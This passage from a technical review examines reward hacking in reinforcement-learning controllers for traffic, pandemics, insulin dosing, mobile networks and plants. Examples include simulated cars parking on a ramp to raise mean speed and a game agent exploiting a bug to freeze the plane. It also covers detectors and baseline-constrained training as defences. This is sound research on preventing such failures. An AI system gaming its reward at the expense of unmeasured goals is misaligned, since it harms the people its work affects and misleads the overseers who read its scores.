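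These definitions are useful as a warning, but they don't measure how much harm hacking would do. The factory's reward is hackable from the start, yet most of the training improved the factory. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts complicated policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from hackability whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an incomplete score causes hacking only when the optimiser can exploit the gap. Less strict definitions exist, including one in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) that compares the proxy's best policy with a reference policy.

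### Stopping early

If almost any proxy can go wrong under enough optimisation, designers can limit the optimisation. The factory's owner would like training to stop at (10, 10, 10), but the reward keeps rising smoothly past that point, so it doesn't show when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the true reward. The law in the title is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

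To test how often the problem occurs, the team first generated small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a random true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell at some point as they optimised the proxy harder. This percentage depends on how the team drew the random rewards, so it doesn't estimate the risk in a real plant, where measures often compete for the same budget.

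Their explanation uses the same space of visit counts. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, because no policy can take an action more than 100% of the time. Training starts inside the shape and moves roughly in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, this improves both. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The risk increases with each turn.

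The designer supplies an angle θ, the largest plausible difference between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the steepest possible gain. To see where the sine comes from, suppose training now moves at an angle φ to the proxy. It gains cos φ × ‖R‖ per unit of distance. The worst possible true reward lies a further θ away, so it starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. With θ = 10°, training stops once the gain is below 17% of the steepest possible. With θ = 30°, it stops at 50%.

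The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the simulated world. The loss is large because the rule protects against the worst possible true reward, while most of the other possible true rewards would have kept rising. The rule also relies on the designer's estimate of the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the result can be as bad as if training had never stopped early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but experts who overlook a measure will probably choose too small an angle.

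They also found that the problem was less severe in agents with short horizons. This offers little reassurance about a plant whose equipment wears slowly, because the experiments discounted late losses as heavily in the true reward as in the proxy.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, so that training can continue without relying on a single one. The set must still contain something close to the true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a different kind of harm, in which a bad outcome scores too low to be the final result of training but high enough for training to stall near it. This may have happened when the simulated cars of Jaeger and colleagues stood still, collecting points for position and heading.

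### Paying for only part of the work

Economists studied the same problem earlier, in wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces but of lower quality. If inspectors enforce quality, the workers may instead neglect or abuse the machines they share. Adding one missing measure can therefore shift the damage to another that is still left out.

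The model shows how strongly to reward the measured task. If the workers' dislike of risk is left aside, the best pay per unit of measured effort is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the effort withdrawn from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose B₁ is €10 and B₂ is €8. The best rate is €6 if each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, and €2 if it displaces a whole unit. If each extra unit of measured work instead adds half a unit of unmeasured work, the best rate is €14.

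When the unmeasured task is essential, as attention to detail is for a home builder, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, because people do some of their work properly without a bonus. Control engineers can't copy this directly, since a policy trained with a constant reward has nothing to learn from. Weakening the whole incentive doesn't help either, because multiplying the entire reward by 0.6 leaves the best policy unchanged. A smaller weight on output helps only if the reward contains something else that competes with output.

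Other remedies in the paper carry over better. When employers can't measure performance well, they restrict what workers may do, which corresponds to a constraint on the policy. They can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Luo and colleagues did something similar in their cooling project by leaving the number of running chillers to hand-written rules.

Owning equipment also gives people a reason to maintain it. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant also loses part of its value, which balances the strong incentive to increase sales. Including the equipment's remaining life in the reward at the end of a training run gives a policy a similar reason to maintain it.

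Two recent papers connect this theory to AI. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in the same family of models.

### When leaving a measure out does no harm

Leaving a measure out of the reward is harmless if the policy can't affect that measure. In the antenna simulator of Aumayr and colleagues, tilt never changed capacity, so removing capacity from the reward would have changed nothing. But the policy must also be unable to affect the measure on the real equipment, because a simulator may leave out effects that actions really have, as a house model without humidity does.

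An omitted measure can also improve along with the rewarded ones. Suppose maintenance reduces breakdowns soon enough to affect the factory's measured output, so that the reward is in effect ln x + ln y + 0.2 ln z. The best split for this reward is about (13.6, 13.6, 2.7), which gives a true objective of 6.23, slightly above its starting value. In this example, an indirect weight on maintenance equal to a fifth of the owner's own weight is enough to prevent a net loss. With half the owner's weight, the true objective would reach 6.76.

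Old records are weak evidence that improving a rewarded measure will also improve one left out of the reward. Output and maintenance may have risen together because good managers looked after both, but a trained policy can raise one without the other. Engineers need to know whether the two still rise together under the new policy.

Finally, a constraint can protect the omitted measure. If the factory must spend at least 5 units on maintenance, the policy ends at (12.5, 12.5, 5) and the true objective is 6.66. A minimum of 2.7 units is enough to keep the factory from ending up worse than it started. But the constraint has to apply to the right quantity. A minimum number of maintenance hours doesn't guarantee machines in good condition, because the policy still earns more reward by choosing the hours that interrupt production least.

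## Experiments with incomplete rewards

The omitted-measure theorem does not establish how far an unscored measure will fall or how often training reaches that point in practice. Simulators can help answer these questions because they compute both the true objective and the proxy reward. Researchers train a policy on the proxy alone, then check what happened to the measures it omits.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study of this kind. (They are a different team from the one behind the power-grid benchmark PowerZooJax.) They used four simulators:

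- **Road traffic.** A few automated cars drive among simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can but brake when they get close to the car in front.
- **A pandemic.** Each day, the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes, the policy decides how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
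- **A video game.** The policy flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

The team wrote nine faulty proxies for these simulators, covering three kinds of error. A proxy can give the right measures the wrong weights, use the wrong measure for what people want, or apply the right measure to only part of the system. The last two columns of the table show whether the true reward fell as the team made the policy's neural network larger, and whether it fell abruptly.

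| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Error | True reward fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Harm to health penalised too little | Weights | No | No |
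| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement weighted too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of game score | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The researchers chose the faults themselves, so five of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four with a wrong measure. This difference is plausible because a measure with too small a weight still has some protection. In the factory example, a fifth of the owner's weight on maintenance was enough to prevent a net loss.

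### The car that stopped on the ramp

In the best-known of the nine cases, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The policy controls the acceleration of the automated cars, based on their position and speed and those of the cars directly in front and behind. The true objective is mainly a short average commute. The proxy is the mean speed of all the cars, which seems almost the same.

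Policies with small networks merged the automated car onto the highway, which slowed traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which raised both the mean speed and the average commute time.

Some invented figures show how both can happen. Suppose 20 cars are on a 1.5 km stretch of highway and one is on the ramp, with the same distance to go:

| | The car merges | The car stays parked |
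|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 25 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Mean speed | 25 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Commute of each highway car | 60 s | 50 s |
| Commute of the ramp car | 60 s | still rising |

Parking the car saves the other drivers a combined 200 seconds. The average commute is back to 60 seconds once the parked car's own commute reaches 260 seconds, and it rises to 219 seconds once the parked car's commute reaches an hour. The mean speed is still 28.6 metres per second.

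Mean speed and commute time differ as measures because speed can't fall below zero. A parked car can reduce the mean speed only by its own share, 1/21 here, while its commute time has no upper limit. A policy rewarded for mean speed can therefore stop a few cars completely if this helps many others slightly. A weighted sum allows the same kind of trade-off, but here the exchange rate follows from using speed as the measure and nobody chose it deliberately.

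The figures also suggest that the change was abrupt because merging slowly earns less reward than either merging quickly or parking. A car that joins the highway at 10 metres per second holds up everybody behind it and lowers the mean speed, so a policy that merges more and more slowly loses reward before it gains any by stopping. This doesn't explain why larger networks switch to parking and smaller ones don't.

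### Cars that nobody counts

In the scope case, the proxy measured speed only near the merge. The true reward again fell abruptly. Pan and colleagues compare this proxy to one used by a city that monitors only its highways, because monitoring every road would cost too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Cars held up outside the monitored stretch don't lower the proxy reward, and keeping them out leaves more room for the cars inside.

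*Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), an earlier traffic study, contained an accidental error of this kind. Automated cars had to manage traffic arriving on two routes, and the reward was highest when cars travelled close to 15 metres per second. The policy blocked the entrance to one route so that cars on the other could go extremely fast. The simulator registered a car's speed only after the car had entered the network, so the reward didn't count the cars stuck behind the blockage. The team wanted cars to travel in groups, so the reward also favoured a mixture of fast and slow cars over a uniform speed, which probably encouraged the blockage.

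The team fixed the blockade with two penalties, one for each car standing still and another for each car slower than 0.3 metres per second. The reward still left out the waiting cars, but it now penalised the car that blocked them. The penalties worked because the researchers had seen the blockade and knew what to penalise.

Real sensors also have limits like this. A mobile network gets few measurements from phones without a signal, and a detector at a junction may not detect the end of a long queue.

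### Larger networks, longer training and finer control

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by changing the width and depth of both the actor and the critic, which altered the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. For the mean-speed proxy, the small policy network that the team later used as its example of acceptable driving had a single hidden layer of only four units.

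Size is only one way to make a policy more capable, so the team tried three others, each in one simulator:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, a policy with too little weight on smooth movement improved on both rewards at first. With further training the proxy reward kept rising and the true reward fell.
- **Precision of the actions.** In traffic, the team rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
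- **Quality of the sensors.** In the pandemic, more testing gave the policy a better picture of the infections. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

The Riverraid result qualifies the table above, which lists a proxy of this kind as harmless. The proxy did no harm as the network grew, but it did as training continued. A designer who has tested a reward against one kind of improvement in the agent can't assume that it will withstand others.

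The results for precision and sensors are harder to interpret. The more capable agents gained hardly any proxy reward, although Pan and colleagues present them as exploiting the proxy. A simpler explanation is that many policies earn nearly the same proxy reward, and a more flexible policy can earn it in more ways, including some that are bad for the omitted measures. Training on the proxy does not discourage these. If so, coarse controls protect the measures outside the reward, much as half-hour steps protected the compressor in the Madrid house.

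The abrupt changes matter most for testing. In the invented factory, training gradually went from helpful to harmful, and an owner who plotted maintenance every week would have seen it fall. In the highway merge, tests on ever larger networks would have shown nothing worrying until the car stopped. A pilot with a small controller is therefore weak evidence of how a larger one will behave, even if the reward function is identical. However, the proxy reward rose sharply at the same point, so an unexpected jump in the score is a reason to check what the policy is doing.

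Some of the "true" rewards are less convincing than others. In the pandemic case, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both the average level of restrictions and the number of patients in intensive care low. It did badly on the true reward because restrictions are unpopular when people see little illness, but many health officials would still prefer it. In the glucose case, the larger policy lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. The paper priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and at those prices the safer treatment cost more. It counted this as a failure for a patient short of money.

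With the second Riverraid proxy, by contrast, leaving out the game score did no harm overall. The larger policies flew better, shot less and survived longer, and they scored points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, so it survived without shooting.

### What correlation shows

Pan and colleagues tested whether these proxies were unrelated to what people wanted. They measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 runs of a policy that had completed less than 1% of its training, and again over 30 runs of the policy that had reached the highest proxy reward.

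In most cases the proxy reward was clearly positively correlated with the true reward, yet the true reward still fell. The correlation was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, but still high. Among the four environments tested, only the highway merge with the mean-speed proxy had a negative correlation. Measuring the correlation is of some use, since proxies that correlated very closely with the true reward caused no problems, but the true reward could still fall when the correlation was merely good.

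How well a proxy reward correlates with the true objective depends on which behaviour the researchers sample. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the correlation under a policy that imitated human drivers, and found that high mean speed correlated well with short commutes, even in the highway merge. People hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there, so a record of human driving contains almost no cases where mean speed is high but commutes are long. Training then produced those cases. A plant's old logs also contain almost no cases where the proxy and the true objective diverge.

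### Repeating the experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues also reran three of the simulations. They trained five policies per task on the proxy alone and compared them with a base policy, which imitated an established controller or, in the pandemic, a mixture of real and hand-written strategies. They count a result as reward hacking if the trained policy does worse than the base policy on the true reward, which is a sensible test for a plant that already has a working controller. The table shows the median true rewards, where numbers closer to zero are better:

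| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In the highway merge, training on mean speed produced a result 25 times worse than imitating human drivers, even though the policies started as copies of the sensible base policy. The last column shows that the algorithm could find much better policies when it had the right reward.

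These experiments confirm that the proxies can do great harm, but they don't measure how likely that harm is. The team adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking would occur, because they wanted to test whether keeping the policy close to the base policy would prevent it. They also used only one network size per task, so they didn't retest the abrupt changes. In the glucose task they swapped the two rewards, making the patient's health the true objective and the cost of treatment part of the proxy. This version is a better example of a bad proxy, since few people would accept dangerous glucose levels to save money on insulin.

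*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which uses human preferences to correct such proxies, also found that automated cars trained on mean speed blocked the ramp. Several teams have now seen this behaviour, but always in versions of the same traffic simulator.

### Catching a bad policy before it runs

In a live system, engineers may rarely or never see the true objective. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a program could detect a bad policy without access to that objective. The program compares other policies with one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible.

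Their detectors work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, five times for traffic and 32 times for the pandemic.
2. At regular intervals, work out how likely the unknown policy is to choose each possible action in the present situation, and how likely the trusted policy would be to choose it.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Use the average distance over the run, or the range between the largest and the smallest, as the policy's score. A high score suggests a bad policy.

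One author labelled policies as acceptable or problematic, leaving out the doubtful ones, and the team tested the detectors on the resulting 74. The percentages below are the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Task | Policies | Bad ones | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
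| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed counted in one place | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, mean speed | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector did well on some tasks and little better than guessing on others. A third version, with a different formula for the average distance, did slightly worse than guessing on the pandemic. An engineer with a new plant wouldn't know which detector to trust. The samples are also tiny. With seven bad policies and three good ones, there are only 21 pairs to compare, so one pair changes the result by almost five percentage points.

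The team also reported F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad policies caught. These scores make the detectors look better than they are. The highest F1 score on the first task was 0.824, which a detector would also get by flagging all ten policies.

One weakness of the method is that it measures difference, not harm, so a policy that is much better than the trusted one also looks suspicious. Laidlaw and colleagues describe how a harmful policy can also look similar to the trusted one. In the glucose task, a policy could choose doses only slightly smaller than the trusted policy's and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because the small differences added up. They recommend comparing the situations that the policies lead to. For a plant, this would mean comparing temperatures and tank levels as well as valve commands.

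Later detectors have better reported results, but few would suit a plant. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them on games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. On 2,156 runs labelled by experts, 78.4% of the alarms were correct and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking. But two of the six compare the proxy with the true reward, which a plant operator usually can't compute. An operator who could compute it would do better to train on it. Another detector flags unusual sequences of actions and needs only a record of normal behaviour, so it would be easier to use in a plant.

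*RH-Detect* (October 2026) is a benchmark that uses language models as the detectors. The best models ranked a bad example above a good one 96% of the time, while the weakest did so 82% of the time and raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless examples. The benchmark's categories include "style gaming", which has no obvious counterpart in a pump or a power transformer, so the scores are weak evidence of how well these models would detect a bad plant controller.

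### Removing terms from a traffic-light reward

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what the part contributes. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, did this with the reward for the traffic lights at a simulated junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. The lights go through four green phases in a fixed order, and the policy chooses how long each lasts, from 15 to 60 seconds. The reward for each phase is

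r = 0.3N − 0.3Q − 0.03W

where N is the number of vehicles that get through, Q is the number queuing and W is their accumulated waiting time, the last two per lane. Alsaqabi trained one policy with the full reward and others with one or both of the penalties removed. The results are averages over normal demand and demand 15% higher and lower:

| Controller | Average delay per vehicle | Average queue |
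|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 27.8 s | 11.7 vehicles |
| Without the waiting penalty | 30.7 s | 12.9 vehicles |
| Without the queue penalty | 32.7 s | 13.7 vehicles |
| Without either penalty | 76.6 s | 30.0 vehicles |
| Fixed timing | 49.1 s | 20.3 vehicles |
| Timing adjusted to the queue by a rule | 41.9 s | 17.5 vehicles |

Removing one penalty did little harm because the other covers almost the same thing. A vehicle in a queue is also waiting. The two test measures overlap even more. Delay is the total time vehicles spend standing still divided by the number of vehicles, and the average queue is the same total divided by the length of the day. If the number of vehicles stays the same, both must change by the same percentage, as they did when either penalty was missing.

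With both penalties gone, the reward counted only vehicles that got through, and the policy did far worse than fixed timing. Alsaqabi's explanation is that it no longer had a useful basis for sharing out green time. The way the reward adds up may also have misled it. The junction handles about 36,000 vehicles a day whichever of the working controllers runs it, so a policy can hardly raise the daily total. But it receives its points once per green phase, and the discount factor of 0.995 gives it a horizon of about 200 phases. With the shortest greens, 200 phases last one hour, and with the longest they last three and a half. A policy that always chose the longest green would therefore collect about three and a half times as many points within its horizon, without letting through a single extra car. (This is a calculation from the published settings, not a result from the paper.)

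The policy trained only on throughput seems to have had the lowest throughput of all. In the published figures, its delay was 175.5% higher than with the full reward, but its queue was only 157.2% longer, which implies that about 7% fewer vehicles got through.

The ablation's five random seeds seem to have varied the simulated traffic but not the training, so the difference between removing one penalty and removing the other could be due to luck in training. The simulator assumes that every vehicle is a passenger car and that nobody runs a red light. The traffic volumes come from real sensors at the junction, but the rate at which queues clear is a default value. The study reports average delay but not the longest wait, although the fixed order and the 60-second maximum ensure that no approach stays red for much more than three minutes.

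In most experiments elsewhere in infrastructure, removing a term from the reward worsened the quantity it measured. The helicopter rig used five times as much voltage without its penalty on fluctuations, and the simulated power grid overloaded its lines six times as often when the reward included only cost. The main exception is the learned plasma controller, which used less coil voltage than the controllers it was compared with, even though its reward had no penalty on effort.

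Adding penalties can also cause problems. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that heavy penalties may teach a simulated grid controller to crash the grid early. The team therefore made the reward positive in most situations and limited how negative it could become. The constant in the microreactor's reward reduces the same incentive.

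### Evidence from live systems

The research literature seems to contain no case of reward hacking in a live mobile network, power grid, industrial plant or road vehicle. There may be cases in news reports or companies' internal records. The closest example is the cooling controller that saved energy by exploiting a disagreement between two sensors, though it broke no limits.

Road traffic comes closest to a large live test of such a policy. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang et al., 2024) describes learned controllers that ran in 100 vehicles on a highway, in the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic up to 2023. The cars were meant to damp stop-and-go waves, in which one driver's braking spreads backwards through traffic.

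A car rewarded for saving energy can do so at the expense of an omitted measure, such as throughput, by leaving a very large gap in front. In simulations based on recorded highway driving, *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that allowing a larger gap saved more energy but let fewer vehicles through. The designers therefore set a maximum gap, above which the car has to close the distance. With this limit, energy use on one recorded trip fell by more than 15% and throughput by 5%. Without it, the energy savings would have been larger, but a report of those savings alone would not have shown the greater loss of throughput.

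The lack of known cases in live systems is weak evidence that those systems are safe. Few learned controllers run unattended, and many of those that do have limits or a trusted controller around them. Designers also adjust a reward until the visible faults disappear, as the driving researchers did, so any faults left in deployed policies are ones nobody noticed. A car parked on a ramp would draw complaints within minutes, but if a pump wore out two years early, operators might never trace the problem to the reward function.

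Simulations can show, cheaply and without hurting anyone, that a particular reward permits a particular failure and how that failure works. They can't show how often it would happen in practice, because researchers choose the faults and sometimes tune the training to bring them out. The simulations also leave out the people who would step in, such as the driver of the parked car. Some failures, like the frozen plane in Riverraid, occur only in the simulator, and others never appear because the simulator doesn't compute the measure that gets worse.

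Better records would help to fill this gap. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a public document for each deployed system, with a log of every change to the reward and the reason for it. One hypothetical example is a policy that smooths traffic at a freeway exit. Over several versions, the operators receive complaints, lengthen the planning horizon and start to monitor measures they had left out.

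## Keeping a learned controller close to a trusted one

Many proxy rewards are reliable only in ordinary operation. Mean speed, for example, is a good guide to commute times unless a car parks on the ramp. A designer who can't find a better reward formula can instead limit how far training moves the policy from the baseline controller, meaning the trusted controller or human practice already in use. This limit shapes the policy during training, whereas shields check actions while the plant is running.

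Unfamiliar situations are risky for two reasons. The records contain too little evidence to predict what an action will lead to, a problem that baseline bootstrapping addresses. The reward may also no longer match what people want, which penalties on unfamiliar situations address.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method for learning a policy from a fixed log of the baseline controller's decisions, without trying anything new on the real system. The new policy is meant to perform at least as well as the baseline, so the method copies the baseline wherever the log contains too little evidence to do better.

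Vannella and colleagues applied this method to antenna tilt:

1. The baseline controls the antennas for a while. Each record contains a cell's tilt and its coverage, capacity and quality scores, the action (tilt up, tilt down or no change), the reward and the scores that followed.
2. The algorithm counts how often the log contains each action in each state.
3. It marks an action as uncertain if the count is below a threshold, N.
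4. Uncertain actions keep the probability that the baseline gave them.
5. The rest of the probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated return.

Suppose that in a certain state the baseline tilts down 50% of the time, changes nothing 40% of the time and tilts up 10% of the time. The log contains 60, 48 and 12 examples of these actions, and the threshold is 20. Tilting up is below the threshold, so the learned policy keeps it at 10% even if it has the best estimate, because with only 12 examples that could be luck. If changing nothing has a better estimate than tilting down, it gets the other 90%.

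The same rule applies when the algorithm estimates returns. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the return after taking action a in state s, assumes that the policy will take the action with the highest estimate in the next state. If the estimates are −1.0 for tilting down, −0.8 for no change and −0.2 for tilting up, it uses −0.2, and the lucky estimate spreads to every state that leads there. With bootstrapping, the value of the next state is

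0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.74

The threshold N controls how cautious the method is. If N is very large, every action counts as uncertain and the policy copies the baseline. If N is zero, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning.

Coverage and quality vary continuously, so the exact same state almost never recurs. Vannella and colleagues therefore use a "pseudo-count" based on the distances between the current state and the recorded ones. Their printed formula adds up these distances, which gives distant records more weight than nearby ones. This is probably a misprint, because an action's pseudo-count would then be highest in states unlike any in the log.

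### Better than the rules on 21 cells

The team tested the method on a simulated network of 7 base stations with 21 cells and 2,000 phones. One baseline was a rule-based controller from real networks. The other was a Q-learning agent whose training they stopped after 500 steps, before it had finished learning. They ran each experiment 20 times. Rewards closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Average reward | Average of the worst 5% of runs | Worst cell |
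|---|---|---|---|
| Random tilting | −0.562 | −0.649 | −0.681 |
| Unfinished Q-learning | −0.327 | −0.448 | −0.527 |
| Bootstrapped from unfinished Q-learning | −0.278 | −0.399 | −0.486 |
| Existing rules | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| Bootstrapped from the rules | −0.151 | −0.224 | −0.295 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

(The paper prints the worst-cell result for the policy bootstrapped from the rules as +0.295, but it has almost certainly lost its minus sign.)

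Bootstrapping from the rules closed 87% of the gap between the rules and the best policy found. The improvement in the worst cell is more striking, because that cell had performed almost as badly under the rules as under random tilting. The method closed only 26% of the gap when it started from the unfinished agent, so the quality of the baseline matters.

The experiment provides less evidence about ordinary Q-learning, because the only Q-learning agent in the comparison is the unfinished one. The results don't include an ordinary agent trained on the same log, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from copying the baseline and how much from learning from good records.

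The paper also gives puzzling settings for the results in the table, with a log of 100 records and a threshold of 100. Hardly any action could reach a count of 100 in so few records, so the policy should have copied the rules and gained nothing. Elsewhere the paper gives a threshold of 10 for the same 87% gain, which makes more sense.

Another possible explanation is that the finished policy doesn't copy the baseline when it runs. According to the paper, the policy chooses actions at random, giving higher probability to those with higher estimates, so the baseline affects only the estimates. Such a policy can still improve on the baseline, but it may take a rarely recorded action more often than the baseline did, so the guarantee proved by Laroche and colleagues may not apply.

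The threshold was hard to choose. Vannella and colleagues tried values from 5 to 300. The policy trained from the unfinished agent beat its baseline at every value, but the policy trained from the rules had widely varying results, especially in the worst cell. They suspect this is because the rules nearly always prescribe the same action in a given state, so the log contains few alternatives to learn from. Luo and colleagues had similar trouble in their cooling project with logs from a controller that rarely varied its settings. An operator with a very consistent controller may therefore need to vary its actions slightly, within safe limits, when recording a log for training.

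A fixed threshold also creates an arbitrary boundary. With N = 20, the policy has no freedom over an action with 19 examples but full freedom over one with 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead lets the policy depart further from the baseline as the estimates become more certain. This version is less conservative and still has a safety guarantee.

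Both versions require the baseline's action probabilities, which nobody has written down if people run the plant by hand. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimated them from the log. They proved that the resulting policy still has a guarantee relative to the true baseline, and in their tests it performed almost as well as a policy computed with the true probabilities.

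All these guarantees apply only to the reward recorded in the log. If that reward omits pump wear, a policy can score better than the baseline and still wear out the pump sooner.

### A proxy that works for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues tackle the faulty reward itself. They call a proxy r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a correlation coefficient of r, above zero, over the states and actions that the baseline visits:

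r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / σ] × [(true reward − its mean) / σₜ]

Here σ and σₜ are the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward under the baseline. As in their experiments, reward hacking means doing worse than the baseline on the true reward. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, almost every proxy is hackable. The new definition instead describes what makes a proxy reasonable, and it allows such a proxy to be completely wrong in situations the baseline never encounters.

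The remedy is to keep the policy out of those situations. To measure how far it strays, Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure, μ. It consists of the discounted visit counts from the theory of unhackable proxies, scaled to add up to 1 so that they can be read as shares of time. The distance between a policy's occupancy μ and the baseline's occupancy μ₀ is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

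In an invented example, a machine runs at normal temperature 89% of the time under the baseline, warm 10% of the time and hot 1% of the time. One new policy moves five percentage points of running time from normal to warm, which gives χ² = 0.028. Another moves five points from normal to hot, which gives χ² = 0.253, nine times as much. Both policies move the same amount of running time, but the baseline's records contain much less evidence about a hot machine. If the baseline never ran the machine hot, the second policy's χ² would be infinite.

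The main theorem gives a lower limit for the improvement in the true reward:

(gain in true reward) / σₜ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy) / σ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are averages per step relative to the baseline. The designer can't compute the left side, since the true reward is unknown, but can train the policy to raise the right side. This amounts to maximising

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

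Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the proxy's standard deviation is 5 points. Then λ is 5 × √(1 − 0.36), or 4. The policy that runs the machine hot more often has a √χ² of 0.50, so its penalty is 2.0 points per step. If this policy raises the proxy by 1.5 points, the theorem does not guarantee that the true reward improves, but if it raises the proxy by 2.3 points, the true reward must rise by at least 0.10 standard deviations. With perfect correlation, λ would be zero and no penalty would be necessary.

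The penalty doesn't by itself keep changes small. If the machine ran hot 3.5% of the time instead of 6%, halfway between the baseline and the new policy, both the gain and the penalty would halve. The full change would therefore still score higher. The formula penalises moves towards rare conditions more than moves towards common ones, but once a move is worthwhile, it's worth making as large as the plant allows. (This follows from the formula and is not a result in the paper.)

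A real plant has too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy ratio μ/μ₀ with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the new policy's situations from the baseline's. In each training round, the algorithm collects runs from both policies, updates the discriminator, subtracts a penalty from the reward in situations that the new policy visits more than the baseline does, and then updates the new policy.

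### Why similar actions aren't enough

A simpler approach is to penalise differences between the two policies' actions, which an algorithm can calculate directly from their probabilities. But the effects of small differences can build up. Suppose a town uses 100 cubic metres of water an hour from a reservoir that holds 1,000. The baseline pumps in 100 cubic metres an hour and keeps the reservoir full. A new policy pumps in 98 to save electricity. The actions differ by only 2%, but the reservoir is empty after three weeks. A penalty on differences in occupancy would rise as the water level fell, because the level never gets that low under the baseline.

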